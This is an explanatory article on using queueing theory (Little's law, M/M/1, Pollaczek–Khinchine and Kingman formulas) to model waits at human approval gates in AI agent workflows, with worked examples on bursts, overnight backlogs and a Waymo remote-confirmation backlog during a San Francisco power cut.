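# Queueing models of human approval gates in AI workflows

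## What does it mean to treat a human reviewer as a server in a queue?

An approval gate is a point in an AI workflow where a person must accept an action or output before it takes effect. Companies place these gates before payments, deletions and messages to customers, where a mistake by an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal) would be hard to undo. Reviewers can handle only so many requests in an hour, so requests wait. Queueing theory, the mathematical study of waiting lines, began with the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang's 1909 model of calls reaching the Copenhagen telephone exchange. Engineers have since used it to design factories, hospitals and computer networks. In queueing theory, a server is whatever does the work that the line is waiting for, so the servers at an approval gate are the human reviewers.

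### The parts of a gate

*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, part of Cloudflare's developer documentation for building agents, describes a typical gate for expense claims. The workflow checks that the amount is above zero, posts a notice that approval is pending, then calls waitForApproval() and pauses. The claim joins a list of pending approvals, with buttons to approve or reject it. If someone approves it, the workflow processes the expense. If nobody answers within seven days, the wait ends, and the claim either goes to a manager or fails, as the developer chooses. The platform stores the paused workflow, so a wait can last for months without keeping the agent running.

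Each call to waitForApproval() is an arrival, and the arrival rate (λ) is the average number of requests that reach the gate per hour. This is usually much lower than the rate at which the AI system acts, because most gates catch only some actions. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) describes a classifier that hands a case to human experts whenever it cannot narrow its prediction to one answer. It gives the arrival rate at the experts' queue as the total rate of decisions multiplied by the share handed over. A system that makes 100 decisions an hour and hands over 8% of them therefore sends 8 an hour to its reviewers.

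The servers are the people allowed to press the buttons, and the service time (τ) is the time a reviewer spends on a request, not counting its wait. Cloudflare's page includes a version for sensitive operations in which several people must approve, so one request can need more than one service. A request that needs two approvals takes time from two reviewers. The example code adds each new claim to the end of the list but displays the whole list, so reviewers can choose the order of service, starting with the oldest claim or the easiest.

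The developer sets the timeout in one line of code, but the wait depends heavily on the number of reviewers and their working hours, which the code does not set.

For example, suppose a review takes 6 minutes on average, so one reviewer can handle 10 requests an hour, and 8 requests arrive each hour.

| Queueing term | Meaning at the gate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate, λ | requests reaching the gate per hour | 8 |
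| Service time, τ | reviewer time per request | 6 minutes |
| Service rate, μ = 1/τ | requests one reviewer can handle per hour of review time | 10 |
| Number of servers, c | reviewers at work | 1 |
| Waiting time, Wq | time before a reviewer starts on the request | to be found |
| Time in system, W | waiting time plus service time | to be found |
| Backlog, L | requests waiting or under review | to be found |

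### Utilization and review hours

Utilization (ρ) is the review work arriving divided by the review time available. With c reviewers, it equals λ/(cμ). For a single reviewer who does nothing but review, that is 8/10, or 80%.

Few reviewers spend all their time reviewing. In *The optimal number of unreviewed PRs is not zero*, an essay on code review, Begeman (2026) measures utilization against the few hours a week that people have for reviewing once their own work is done. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) build the same idea into a formal model, where capacity C is the number of hours of human attention available per hour of calendar time. They apply C to the scarce layer of reviewers, such as senior staff or specialists who handle escalations, and warn against reading it as headcount.

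A staffing table would list one reviewer whether that person reviews for eight hours a day or two. At 6 minutes a review, the reviewer with eight hours can handle 80 requests a day, and the one with two hours can handle 20. If each receives 18 requests a day, or 1.8 hours of work, the first reviewer's utilization is 22.5% and the second's is 90%.

A request's wait also depends on when in the day the reviewer works. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a task that needs T hours of attention occupies the team for T/C hours of calendar time. If a reviewer gives a quarter of an eight-hour day to the gate, a 6-minute review therefore takes up 24 minutes of the working day. This is a fair approximation for someone who reviews on and off throughout the day, but a poor one for someone who reviews only from nine to eleven each morning. In that case, a request that arrives at 11:05 waits almost 22 hours,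 however low the utilization.

A queue is stable, meaning its backlog does not grow without limit, when its utilization is below 100%. Teams can slightly exceed this limit without noticing. *The Human Bottleneck Problem*, a blog post on human review of AI decisions, describes a system that generates 10,000 cases a day, each taking 30 seconds to review, and ten reviewers with a combined 80 or so usable hours a day. The post gives the team's utilization as nearly 100%. But the cases need 83.3 hours, which is 104% utilization, so the backlog would grow by about 400 cases a day.

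Staffing for exactly 100% utilization is not enough either. *Your Review Queue Is Where the Autonomy Promise Goes to Die* (2026), another practitioner's post, says that four reviewers who each complete 50 items per day break even when 200 arrive. That would be true only if items arrived and reviews finished at regular intervals. When arrivals are irregular, reviewers are sometimes idle, and they cannot make up that time in the next rush. A fifth reviewer would bring utilization down to 80%.

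### Little's law

One relation ties the backlog to the time that requests spend at the gate:

L = λW

The average number of requests at the gate equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time a request spends there, including review. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) reports that a 1954 paper on priority queues assumed a version of this relation. The physicist Philip Morse then proved it for one family of queues in 1958 and challenged readers to find circumstances in which it fails. John Little published a general proof in 1961.

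The proof counts the same total in two ways. Call one request that stays open for one hour a request-hour. Suppose the list at the gate in the example is empty at nine and again at five, and that the 64 requests that come through in between accumulate 32 request-hours. Dividing the 32 request-hours by the 8 hours of the day gives an average of 4 open requests. Dividing them by the 64 requests gives an average of half an hour open per request. Requests arrived at a rate of 8 an hour, and 8 × 0.5 = 4, which is the average number of open requests.

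Let A be the total request-hours, T the length of the period and N the number of requests. Then L = A/T, λ = N/T and W = A/N, so L = λW. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives the physical reason, which is that an item standing in a queue, where it can be counted, is also accumulating waiting time.

Software teams can apply the law directly to pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. In Begeman's example, a team that receives 9 a day, each of which stays open for 2 days, has 18 open. This is an average, and the count on a given morning may be well above or below it, so Begeman's claim that it is "Always" 18 is too strong.

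People most often use Little's law to find the one quantity nobody recorded. Little and Graves describe a student who receives 50 e-mails a day that need a reply and has an average of 150 in the inbox, so a reply takes about three days. A manager can estimate how long requests spend at an approval gate the same way, from a daily count of requests and a few checks of the pending list. The law also holds for any part of the system. For the reviewer alone, excluding the queue, it gives an average of 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 requests under review, which is the utilization calculated above.

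### When the law holds

Little's law is exact for a period that begins and ends with an empty list, as long as every request that enters also leaves. Little and Graves stress that it needs few other conditions. Requests may arrive in clumps, and reviewers may stop for lunch or take requests in any order.

Many gates never empty. For these, the law holds approximately over a long period if two further conditions are met: the backlog is about the same size at the end as at the start, and its average age is not rising or falling. Little and Graves illustrate the age condition with a shop that always stocks 100 dolls and sells about two a week. One replacement doll in ten has a mauve hat, which customers dislike, so after five years about half the stock is mauve and hardly sells. The other dolls sell in less than the 50 weeks given by dividing 100 by 2. The stock stays at exactly 100, but its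 average age rises as the mauve dolls accumulate.

The same thing can happen at an approval gate if reviewers clear the easy requests and leave the awkward ones. The list stays the same length, but the calculated wait is wrong both for the requests that get answered and for those that sit. Timeouts cause a related error: if a team takes L from the whole list but W only from approved requests, the two figures will be inconsistent. A request that expires has also left the gate, so its seven days belong in the average wait.

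The law is a theorem, so data can only show whether its conditions hold and whether the measurements match its terms. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) compares L with λW in the issue records of Apache software projects and finds correlations of 0.73 to 0.83. These are loosely consistent with the law, but a correlation does not show that L equals λW. According to the study, the pattern also does not prove the assumptions behind the stationary model.

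### What the law does not predict

Waits grow steeply near full capacity, but this does not follow from Little's law, L = λW, which includes neither the service time nor the number of reviewers. With 8 arrivals an hour, a backlog of 0.8 and a time in system of 6 minutes, a backlog of 4 and half an hour, and a backlog of 80 and ten hours all satisfy the law. Practitioners still often attribute the growth to it. *The Human Bottleneck Problem* says the law "governs" the unbounded growth of a queue whose arrival rate approaches its service rate, and *Your Review Queue Is Where the Autonomy Promise Goes to Die* goes straight from the formula to the claim that waits explode when arrivals double.

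Choosing among these pairs requires a model of how requests arrive and how long reviews last. *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026), a short tutorial, correctly explains that the backlog comes from a model of the queue, and that Little's law only converts it into time. Above full capacity, the long-run law does not apply because the backlog grows without limit and has no long-run average.

A manager who measures a half-hour average today can't conclude from Little's law that it will stay the same if requests rise by 20%. The new average may be several times higher. Little described the exact version of the law as being in "the measurement business, not the forecasting business".

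Many writers on software management cite the law as proof that limiting the number of open items shortens the time each one takes. *Queueing Theory*, a guide for large development organisations, calls this a myth because the law's conditions often don't hold in software work. A simpler objection is that if a gate accepts no more than ten open requests, the eleventh may just wait somewhere else. The average time at the gate then falls, but the agent doesn't get its answer any sooner.

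### The shorthand for queueing models

Forecasts need assumptions about arrivals and service, which queueing theorists summarise in a three-part code giving the pattern of arrivals, the pattern of service times and the number of servers. In this code, M stands for "memoryless". For arrivals, it means that requests come independently of one another at a constant average rate, known as Poisson arrivals. For service, it means that review times are exponentially distributed, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If the mean review time is 6 minutes, about 63% of reviews finish within 6 minutes and about 5% take longer than 18.

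- **M/M/1** has Poisson arrivals, exponential service times and one reviewer.
- **M/G/1** keeps the Poisson arrivals and the single reviewer but allows any ("general") distribution of service times; Bartolucci and Vivo use it, treating a whole team as one server.
- **M/M/c** has Poisson arrivals, exponential service times and c reviewers who share one line.

In their basic form, all three assume that reviewers work at the same pace no matter how long the line is, and that requests keep arriving at the same rate even if agents stop work while they wait.

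*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposal for building legal obligations into the software that runs agents, models the people who answer an agent's escalations as servers in an M/M/c queue. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and Besanson argues that whether a human is in the loop is "a measurable property of the queueing system". By this measure, a human is in the loop if an answer arrives while the action can still be stopped or undone. In Besanson's worked example, software holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 10 minutes and denies it if no decision comes. Besanson's general rule compares that window with the waiting time alone, but the review also has to fit inside it. If a review takes 6 minutes on average, about 4 minutes remain for the wait.

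## Why do waits grow so steeply as reviewers approach full capacity?

Many combinations of backlog and delay at a gate satisfy Little's law, so predicting them requires a model of arrivals and reviews. For the example gate, which receives 8 requests an hour, the simplest such model, M/M/1, gives an average backlog of 4 requests and an average time at the gate of half an hour.

### The average wait with one reviewer

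A request that joins the end of the line finds, on average, L others at the gate, including the one under review. This assumes Poisson arrivals, which are no more likely when the line is short than when it is long. Requests sent on a schedule can find a shorter line. For example, if an agent sent a request exactly every 12 minutes and each review took exactly 6, every request would find the reviewer free, even though the reviewer is busy half the time.

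Each of the L requests ahead needs τ of the reviewer's time on average. This is true even of the one already under review, because the model's exponential review times have an odd property: however long a review has lasted so far, the average time left is still τ. The new request then needs its own review, so

W = τL + τ = τ(L + 1)

Little's law replaces L with λW. Since λτ is the utilization, ρ,

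W = τ(λW + 1) = ρW + τ

Moving ρW to the left gives W(1 − ρ) = τ, and therefore

W = τ/(1 − ρ)

Subtracting the review itself leaves the wait:

Wq = W − τ = τρ/(1 − ρ)

The steepness comes from the term ρW. When requests spend longer at the gate, the list grows, so the next request spends longer there too. At 50% utilization, each extra minute lengthens the list enough to add another half minute, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two minutes. At 95%, it adds another 57 seconds, then 54, and so on, for a total of twenty minutes.

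| Arrivals per hour | Utilization | Average wait, Wq | Average backlog, L | Requests that wait over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 4 | 11% |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 9 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 minutes | 19 | 58% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 594 minutes | 99 | 90% |

Going from 5 requests an hour to 8 adds 18 minutes to the average wait. Going from 9 to 9.5 adds an hour.

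The last column uses the full distribution of waits for this model, derived in *M/G/1 queue*, a chapter of lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology. A request finds the reviewer free with probability 1 − ρ. Otherwise, its wait is exponentially distributed with mean τ/(1 − ρ). At 95% utilization, 5% of requests start at once and 5% wait almost six hours or longer.

Begeman applies the formula to a team that can review ten pull requests a day. When arrivals rise from 7 a day to 9.5, an increase of 36%, the time each pull request spends open rises from a third of a day to two days. Begeman calls this a sixfold rise in queue time, but the figures include the review itself. The wait alone rises about eightfold, from 0.23 days to 1.9.

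The formula has no threshold, although Begeman also recommends treating a sustained load above about 85% as a warning, on the grounds that the curve bends there. Time at the gate doubles whenever the share of time the reviewer has free halves. A rise in load from 50% to 75% doubles it from 12 to 24 minutes, and a rise from 90% to 95% doubles it from 60 to 120 minutes.

A sensible limit on reviewer utilization depends on how long a request can wait. In Besanson's purchase-order example, the answer has to come within 10 minutes. With one reviewer, 6-minute reviews, and late requests left in the queue, 72% of requests would miss that deadline at 80% utilization, and 43% would still miss it at 50%.

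### Why idle time can't be saved

A reviewer at 80% utilization has 12 spare minutes in the average hour, but a line can still form because those minutes often come when nothing is waiting for review.

Suppose 16 requests arrive over two hours, 4 in the first hour and 12 in the second, and each takes exactly 6 minutes. The reviewer could handle 20 in that time. But the first hour brings only 24 minutes of work, so the reviewer is idle for 36. The second hour brings 72 minutes of work, so at least two requests are unfinished at the end. The backlog forms because the reviewer can't use the idle time in the first hour to work on requests that haven't arrived yet.

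Asanjarani, Nazarathy and Taylor (2020) write this as an equation in *A Survey of Parameter and State Estimation in Queues*. The number of reviews finished by a given time equals the number the reviewer could complete in the elapsed time minus idle time. The reviewer cannot recover idle time later.

High utilization also slows recovery from a rush. New requests keep arriving while the reviewer works through a backlog, so only the reviewer's spare capacity reduces it. If we ignore random variation, as Asanjarani and colleagues do in a first approximation, a backlog of q requests takes qτ/(1 − ρ) to clear. At the example gate, ten waiting requests take 2 hours to clear at 50% utilization, 5 hours at 80% and 20 hours at 95%. Another rush could easily arrive during those 20 hours and add to what remains of the first.

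### Small errors in the load

Nobody knows utilization exactly, and near full capacity a small error in estimating it can make a forecast badly wrong even if the model is right. At 95% utilization, the average wait is 114 minutes, but it is 80 minutes if the true figure is 93% and 194 minutes if it is 97%. The same two-point error at 50% changes the forecast by about half a minute.

Errors in the review time matter as much as errors in the request count. If reviews take 6 minutes and 12 seconds instead of 6 minutes, utilization at 9.5 arrivals an hour is 98.2% and the average wait is about five and a half hours, nearly triple the wait with 6-minute reviews.

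A week of records is too short to estimate the arrival rate precisely enough to predict the wait. At 9.5 requests an hour, a 40-hour week brings 380 on average, but a Poisson count typically varies by about its square root, here about 20. A manager could easily count 360 or 400, which would suggest arrival rates of 9 or 10 an hour. The formula gives a wait of 54 minutes at 9 an hour and no finite wait at 10. To know the rate to within about 1%, the manager would need about 10,000 requests, or half a year of records, and the load may well change in that time.

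If an analyst estimates ρ from data, discards any estimate of 100% or more, and puts the rest into ρ/(1 − ρ) to forecast the backlog, the forecast has an infinite expected value. Estimates just below 100% may be rare, but they produce forecasts so large that they dominate the average. *Some well-behaved estimators for the M/M/1 queue* (2000) starts from this known result and extends it to other measures, including the average wait. *Practical insights on pitfalls in estimating queue performance* (2011) also finds large errors at high utilization or with small samples, and notes that teaching materials seldom discuss these errors.

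A manager could measure the backlog directly instead, but readings taken close together carry much of the same information. If the backlog is long at ten o'clock, it is probably still long at eleven. Asanjarani and colleagues simulated a queue at 90% utilization, took 100 readings of its length and calculated a standard 95% confidence interval for the average. They repeated this 10,000 times for each spacing between readings, the shortest being ten service times, or an hour at the example gate. When readings were closely spaced, the intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

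### Uneven review times

The M/M/1 model assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution. In 1930, Felix Pollaczek published a formula for the average wait under any distribution, and Aleksandr Khinchin restated it in terms of probability two years later. *M/G/1 queue* derives the average wait from the time left on the review in progress.

A new request waits for the reviews of all the requests already in line. If the reviewer is busy, which happens a share ρ of the time, it also waits for the current review to finish. Let Lq be the average number of requests in line, not counting the one under review, and R the average time left on a review in progress. Then

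Wq = τLq + ρR

Little's law, applied to the line alone, gives Lq = λWq. So Wq = ρWq + ρR, and

Wq = ρR/(1 − ρ)

If every review takes the same 6 minutes, R is half of that, or 3 minutes. R is higher when review times vary. Suppose half of the reviews take 2 minutes and half take 10, so the average is still 6. The long reviews fill five-sixths of the reviewer's busy time, so five out of six requests that find the reviewer busy arrive during a long review, which has 5 minutes left on average. The rest arrive during a short one, which has 1 minute left on average. R is therefore about 4.3 minutes.

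The same reasoning works for any mixture. A review of length s takes up busy time in proportion to s, and a request that arrives during it finds s/2 left on average. R is therefore the average of s² divided by twice the average of s. The squared coefficient of variation, cs², is the variance of the review times divided by their squared mean, and with it this becomes

R = τ(1 + cs²)/2

Putting R into the equation for the wait gives the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

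Wq = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] · [(1 + cs²)/2] · τ

Bartolucci and Vivo interpret the formula's three factors as congestion, variability and average service time. Exponential review times have cs² = 1, which makes the variability factor 1 and gives the M/M/1 result. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, cs² would be 0 and the waits would halve, to 12 minutes at 80% utilization and 57 at 95%. The congestion factor would not change, so waits would still climb steeply near full capacity.

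At many gates, review times vary far more than the exponential model assumes. Suppose 91 of every 100 approvals take about 40 seconds each and the other 9 take an hour each. The average is still 6 minutes, but cs² is about 8 and the variability factor is 4.5. At 80% utilization, the average wait rises from 24 minutes to about 108.

The hour-long reviews fill 90% of the reviewer's busy time, so a request that finds the reviewer busy waits an average of 27 minutes just for the current review to finish. Most requests at this gate need less than a minute of attention but wait most of two hours for it. A manager who looked only at the median review time, 40 seconds, would have no reason to expect a line.

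Halving the quick reviews to 20 seconds would cut the average wait only from 108 minutes to 90. Halving the long ones to 30 minutes instead would cut it to about 10 minutes, because that lowers both utilization and the spread of review times.

Asanjarani and colleagues state that the order of service generally does not change the average wait, as long as the server never idles while there is work. This holds only when the order ignores how long each review will take. A reviewer who does the 40-second approvals first will lower the average wait but make the hour-long reviews wait longer.

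Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which AI assistance produces this kind of spread. Tasks done by hand take an hour on average, with a cs² of 0.10. With AI drafts, 85% of tasks need only half an hour of checking, but errors in the rest escape the check and return as rework. The average falls to 0.85 hours, but cs² rises to 1.25, so at equal utilization the AI-assisted tasks would wait about 1.7 times as long. At equal arrival rates, the shorter average also lowers utilization, which reduces waits, while the greater variability increases them.

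Requests that come in bursts wait longer than either model predicts.

### How long the queue takes to settle

The formulas give the average wait over a period long enough that the starting backlog no longer matters. Near full capacity, few gates run unchanged for that long.

*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulated a software team with two reviewers who check code written partly by AI. As the AI-written share rose from zero to 90%, the reviewers' utilization rose from 37% to 94% and the average wait rose from 0.11 hours to 10.74 hours. Some of the increase in waiting time comes from longer reviews, since AI-written changes in the model are larger and slower to check, but most of it comes from higher utilization.

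When AI wrote all the code, utilization reached about 100% and the average wait was 72 hours. The long-run formula gives no finite wait at that load, so the 72-hour average depends on the simulation's length of one simulated year. At the end of that year, the team had not deployed 6.6% of its changes, and Alenezi notes that the median time from commit to deployment would keep growing in a longer run.

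Queueing theorists describe the speed of settling by a relaxation time, a term that Philip Morse brought to the subject in *Stochastic Properties of Waiting Lines*. It works like the time constant of a cooling object: over each relaxation time, the gap between the expected backlog and its long-run average shrinks by a factor of roughly 2.7 or more. Blanc and van Doorn, in *Relaxation times for queueing systems*, give its value for the M/M/1 queue, which in the notation used here is

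τ/(1 − √ρ)²

For reviews averaging 6 minutes, the relaxation time of an M/M/1 queue, the timescale on which it settles into its long-run behavior, is a little over an hour at 50% utilization, 9 hours at 80%, 38 hours at 90% and 156 hours at 95%. At 99% it is almost 4,000 hours, or about two years of 40-hour weeks. These are hours of review time, so a reviewer who spends two hours a day on reviews needs 78 working days to complete 156 hours.

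Blanc and van Doorn explain that the relaxation time overstates how long the queue takes to settle, because the exponential decay is multiplied by another factor that also shrinks with time. *An Empirical Investigation of the Transient Behavior of Stationary Queueing Systems* presents numerical solutions for single-server queues that depend strongly on the initial backlog at first and approach the long-run average roughly exponentially only later.

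For a gate that runs at 95% utilization and starts with an empty list, an approximate calculation from the M/M/1 model gives an expected backlog of about 8 requests after 8 hours, 14 after 40 hours and 18 after 156 hours, compared with a long-run average of 19. If the team clears the list every evening, the expected backlog never gets near 19, and the last request of the day waits about 46 minutes on average instead of the long-run average of 114.

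The long-run formula can also understate waits for some time when a gate starts with a backlog. If 60 requests are open at the start of the week, perhaps after a holiday, and reviewers can clear only half a request an hour more than arrive, about 40 will still be open after a 40-hour week.

### Temporary and lasting overload

If 11 requests an hour reach a reviewer who can handle 10, the M/M/1 formula gives an average time at the gate of minus one hour. This result is meaningless because the formula applies only when the backlog has a long-run average, and above full capacity it doesn't. Each request that arrives on an overloaded afternoon still has a finite number of others ahead of it, so its wait is finite, although writers often describe such a queue as having an infinite wait.

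As long as the reviewer is never idle, the backlog grows by one request an hour, or 8 in an eight-hour day. If the day starts with no backlog, the expected backlog by evening is about 14, because the reviewer loses about 40 minutes of review time on average to idle spells in the morning, before requests build up. A request that arrives at the end of the day waits nearly an hour and a half.

The time needed to clear the bad day's backlog depends on how fast requests arrive afterwards. If arrivals drop back to 8 an hour, the reviewer can handle 2 extra requests an hour and clears the backlog of 14 in about 7 hours. At 9.5 an hour, clearing it takes about 28 hours, most of a working week.

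The table gives approximate expected backlogs for loads just below, at and above capacity, each starting from an empty list. The middle column corresponds to about a month of full-time review and the last to about a year.

| Arrivals per hour | After 8 hours | After 160 hours | After 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 8 | 18 | 19 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 160 |
| 11 | 14 | 170 | 2,010 |

When requests arrive at exactly 10 an hour, the backlog has no long-run average, but it grows only with the square root of time. Asanjarani and colleagues note that such a queue keeps emptying, though the gaps between empty periods can be extremely long. At 11 an hour, the backlog grows in proportion to time, and after a year a new request has 201 hours of reviews ahead of it, or 25 working days.

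After one day, a manager could hardly tell the three gates apart, because each gate's backlog varies from evening to evening by about as much as the difference between 8 and 14. A backlog of 14 one evening could come from a gate that will recover by itself or from one that will be a month behind by the end of the year.

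## What happens when approval requests arrive in bursts?

The M/M/1 and Pollaczek–Khinchine formulas assume Poisson arrivals, but requests from AI agents often depend on one another and arrive at an average rate that changes over time.

Teams often run agents in parallel. If a scheduled job starts ten agents on similar tasks at nine o'clock, all ten may reach the approval step within a few minutes. A shared fault can also cause a burst. When a supplier changes its invoice layout, every agent that reads one of those invoices may escalate it to a person, even if none did the day before. Agents also keep working after reviewers go home, so requests pile up overnight.

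Suppose a fault sends 60 requests at once to the example gate, on top of the usual 8 an hour. With spare capacity for 2 requests an hour, the gate takes about 30 hours of review time to recover, and requests that arrive during that time also wait longer. If this happens once in a 160-hour month, the burst accounts for less than 5% of the month's requests but raises the average wait from 24 minutes to about an hour.

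### Kingman's approximation

In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait when neither arrivals nor reviews follow a convenient pattern:

Wq ≈ [ρ/(1 − ρ)] · [(ca² + cs²)/2] · τ

The congestion and service-time factors are the same as in the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, but the variability factor has ca² in place of the 1. This term is the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals, which a manager can calculate from the arrival times in the gate's log. It is 0 for requests sent on a fixed timer and 1 for Poisson arrivals.

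The formula comes from comparing each request's wait with the next one's. Suppose a request waits 20 minutes, its review takes 6, and the next request arrives 10 minutes after the first. The next request then waits 20 + 6 − 10 = 16 minutes. From one request to the next, the wait changes by the review time minus the time between their arrivals, except that it can't fall below zero.

The average gap is τ/ρ, which is longer than the average review, so the wait tends to drift down by τ(1 − ρ)/ρ at each step. Random variation in reviews and gaps keeps pushing it back up. Near full capacity, the drift is weak, and the average wait is close to the variance of a step divided by twice the drift. Reviews contribute τ²cs² to that variance and gaps contribute τ²ca²/ρ², for a total of about τ²(ca² + cs²) when ρ is close to 1. Dividing this total by 2τ(1 − ρ)/ρ gives Kingman's formula.

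At 80% utilization with exponential review times, raising ca² from 1 to 4 increases the average wait from 24 minutes to about 60, even though the gate receives as many requests as before and the reviewer is no busier. For example, ca² is about 4 when 89% of the gaps between requests average about 4 minutes and 11% average about 33, with both kinds exponentially distributed. An exact calculation for this case gives an average wait of 59 minutes, very close to the approximation of 60.

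### When the approximation fails

*Diffusion approximation for stationary analysis of queues and their networks* (2014) explains that Kingman derived the result as a limit for queues close to full capacity. Asanjarani and colleagues note that in this limit, waits follow an approximately exponential distribution, and forecasting them requires only the means and variances of the gaps between requests and the review times. With an average wait of an hour, about one request in twenty would wait three hours or more.

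Two gates with the same ca² can have quite different waits when they run further below capacity. Suppose requests arrive exactly every 7.5 minutes, apart from extremely rare and long gaps. The gaps can raise ca² to 4, but they make nobody wait. At 80% utilization, the average wait could be as low as about 10 minutes, while Kingman's approximation would still give 60.

For a conservative estimate of the mean wait, a planner can use an upper bound that Kingman published in 1962. *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with $1/(1-\rho)$ scaling* (2017) attributes the bound's lasting popularity to its simplicity and its accuracy near full capacity. The bound uses the full variance of the gaps between requests, τ²ca²/ρ², whereas the approximation sets ρ to 1 in that term. For the gate with a ca² of 4, the bound is 87 minutes.

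Both results require the gaps to be independent, and bursts often break this condition. Suppose the example gate receives 11 requests an hour one week and 5 the next, perhaps because agents run a large job every other week. The average is still 8 an hour, and the gaps have a ca² of only 1.3, so Kingman's approximation gives an average wait of 28 minutes. But for the 40 working hours of the busy week, requests arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, and the average wait over the two weeks is roughly two hours. ca² doesn't depend on the order of the gaps, so it doesn't reflect whether the short ones are clustered.

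The effect of this clustering depends on the load. If both weeks brought half as many requests, the reviewer would never fall behind for long, and the average wait would be just under 6 minutes, compared with 4 for Poisson arrivals at the same average rate. *A Robust Queueing Network Analyzer Based on Indices of Dispersion* (2020) notes more generally that the effect of variable arrivals changes with utilization, and replaces ca² with measures of variation over increasingly long periods. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis, cites work by Patuwo, Disney and McNickle in which correlated arrivals made the average queue more than 30 times longer than independent ones did.

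Kingman's formula also assumes that review times don't depend on when requests arrive. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that busy periods, such as the end of a financial quarter, often also bring harder cases. Long reviews then coincide with short gaps between requests, which makes the line longer than one would expect from the variation in either.

### Requests that arrive in groups

Parallel runs that finish together are simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose requests arrive in groups of b, the groups themselves arrive at random, and review times are exponential. A request waits for the backlog its group finds on arrival, and then for the members of its own group that are ahead of it, of which there are (b − 1)/2 on average. So

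Wq = τL + (b − 1)τ/2

Little's law gives L = λ(Wq + τ), and therefore

Wq = τρ/(1 − ρ) + (b − 1)τ/[2(1 − ρ)]

When approval requests arrive in groups, the total wait is the M/M/1 wait plus the extra wait caused by grouping. With groups of ten at 80% utilization, these are 24 and 135 minutes, for a total of 159 minutes.

| Utilization | Single requests | Groups of five | Groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
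| 50% | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 84 minutes | 159 minutes |
| 90% | 54 minutes | 174 minutes | 324 minutes |
| 95% | 114 minutes | 354 minutes | 654 minutes |

At 80% utilization, a group of requests arrives every 75 minutes on average and takes the reviewer an hour to process. The first request in a group waits 132 minutes on average, and the last waits 186. Most of the delay comes from earlier groups that the reviewer hasn't finished. A request's own group accounts for only 27 minutes of the 159-minute average wait.

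Bursts cause delays even under light loads. Even if the gate were almost always empty, a request in a group of ten would wait an average of 27 minutes for the others. Kingman's formula doesn't capture this delay, because its congestion factor falls to zero as utilization does.

The formula is also inaccurate here at 80% utilization. Nine of every ten gaps are zero and the tenth averages 75 minutes, which makes ca² 19 and gives an estimated wait of 240 minutes. That is too high because a long gap always follows exactly nine zeros, so no group exceeds ten requests. Replacing ca² with the variance of the number of arrivals over a long period divided by its mean, which is 10 for these groups, gives 132 minutes. That matches the wait of the first request in each group but leaves out the time later requests spend waiting behind others in the same group.

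Waits are even longer if group sizes vary. Suppose half the groups contain one request and half contain 19. The average size is still ten, but 95% of requests arrive in a group of 19, and the average wait rises to about 280 minutes.

A team can shorten these waits by staggering its agents' start times. If ten agents do the same job but start at random times through the day, their requests arrive in a pattern closer to a Poisson process, and the wait at 80% utilization falls from 159 minutes towards 24 without any extra review time.

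### The overnight backlog

Suppose agents submit 3 requests an hour around the clock, and one reviewer works eight hours a day and takes exactly 6 minutes per request. The agents send 72 requests a day and the reviewer can handle 80, so utilization is 90%. Requests arrive at a steady pace, so any delays come from the reviewer's schedule rather than chance.

During the 16 hours when nobody reviews, 48 requests accumulate. In the morning the reviewer handles 10 an hour while 3 more arrive, so the backlog falls by 7 an hour and takes nearly 7 hours to clear. A new request gets immediate attention only in the last hour or so of the day.

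Requests wait about 7.6 hours on average, which is about 549 request-hours of waiting divided by 72 requests. The backlog accounts for 48 × 16/2 = 384 of those request-hours as it grows evenly from 0 to 48 over 16 hours, and for about 165 more while the day shift clears it.

The M/M/1 formula gives 54 minutes of review time at 90% utilization, or 2.7 hours of calendar time for a reviewer who works a third of the day. Even 2.7 hours is far too low, because the conversion spreads the reviewer's working hours evenly over day and night.

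A request that arrives just after the reviewer leaves waits 16 hours. One that arrives just before the reviewer returns waits nearly 5 hours, because 48 others are ahead of it. Overnight requests wait 10.4 hours on average, and they make up two-thirds of all requests.

Faster reviews help only a little. If the reviewer could handle 20 requests an hour, utilization would fall to 45%, but the average wait would fall only to 6.3 hours. Even instant reviews would leave the average wait at 5.3 hours, since overnight requests would still wait until morning. Splitting the same eight hours into two four-hour shifts that start twelve hours apart would cut the wait to 3.8 hours without faster reviews.

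A reviewer who can handle 80 requests a day will sometimes fall behind even if an average of only 72 arrive. If requests arrive at random, more than 80 come in on about one day in six, and some are left for the next day. Weekends are a bigger problem. If the agents run all week but the reviewer works five days, 504 requests arrive each week and the reviewer can handle only 400, so the backlog grows without limit, even though utilization on any single working day appears to be 90%.

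### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there were built to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and in uncertain cases they could request confirmation from remote staff that they should proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and a backlog that delayed some answers. Waymo had adopted the confirmation rule when its fleet was smaller.

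Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but confirmation requests didn't rise well above normal until about 5 p.m. Cars waited for answers to their requests, and some stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

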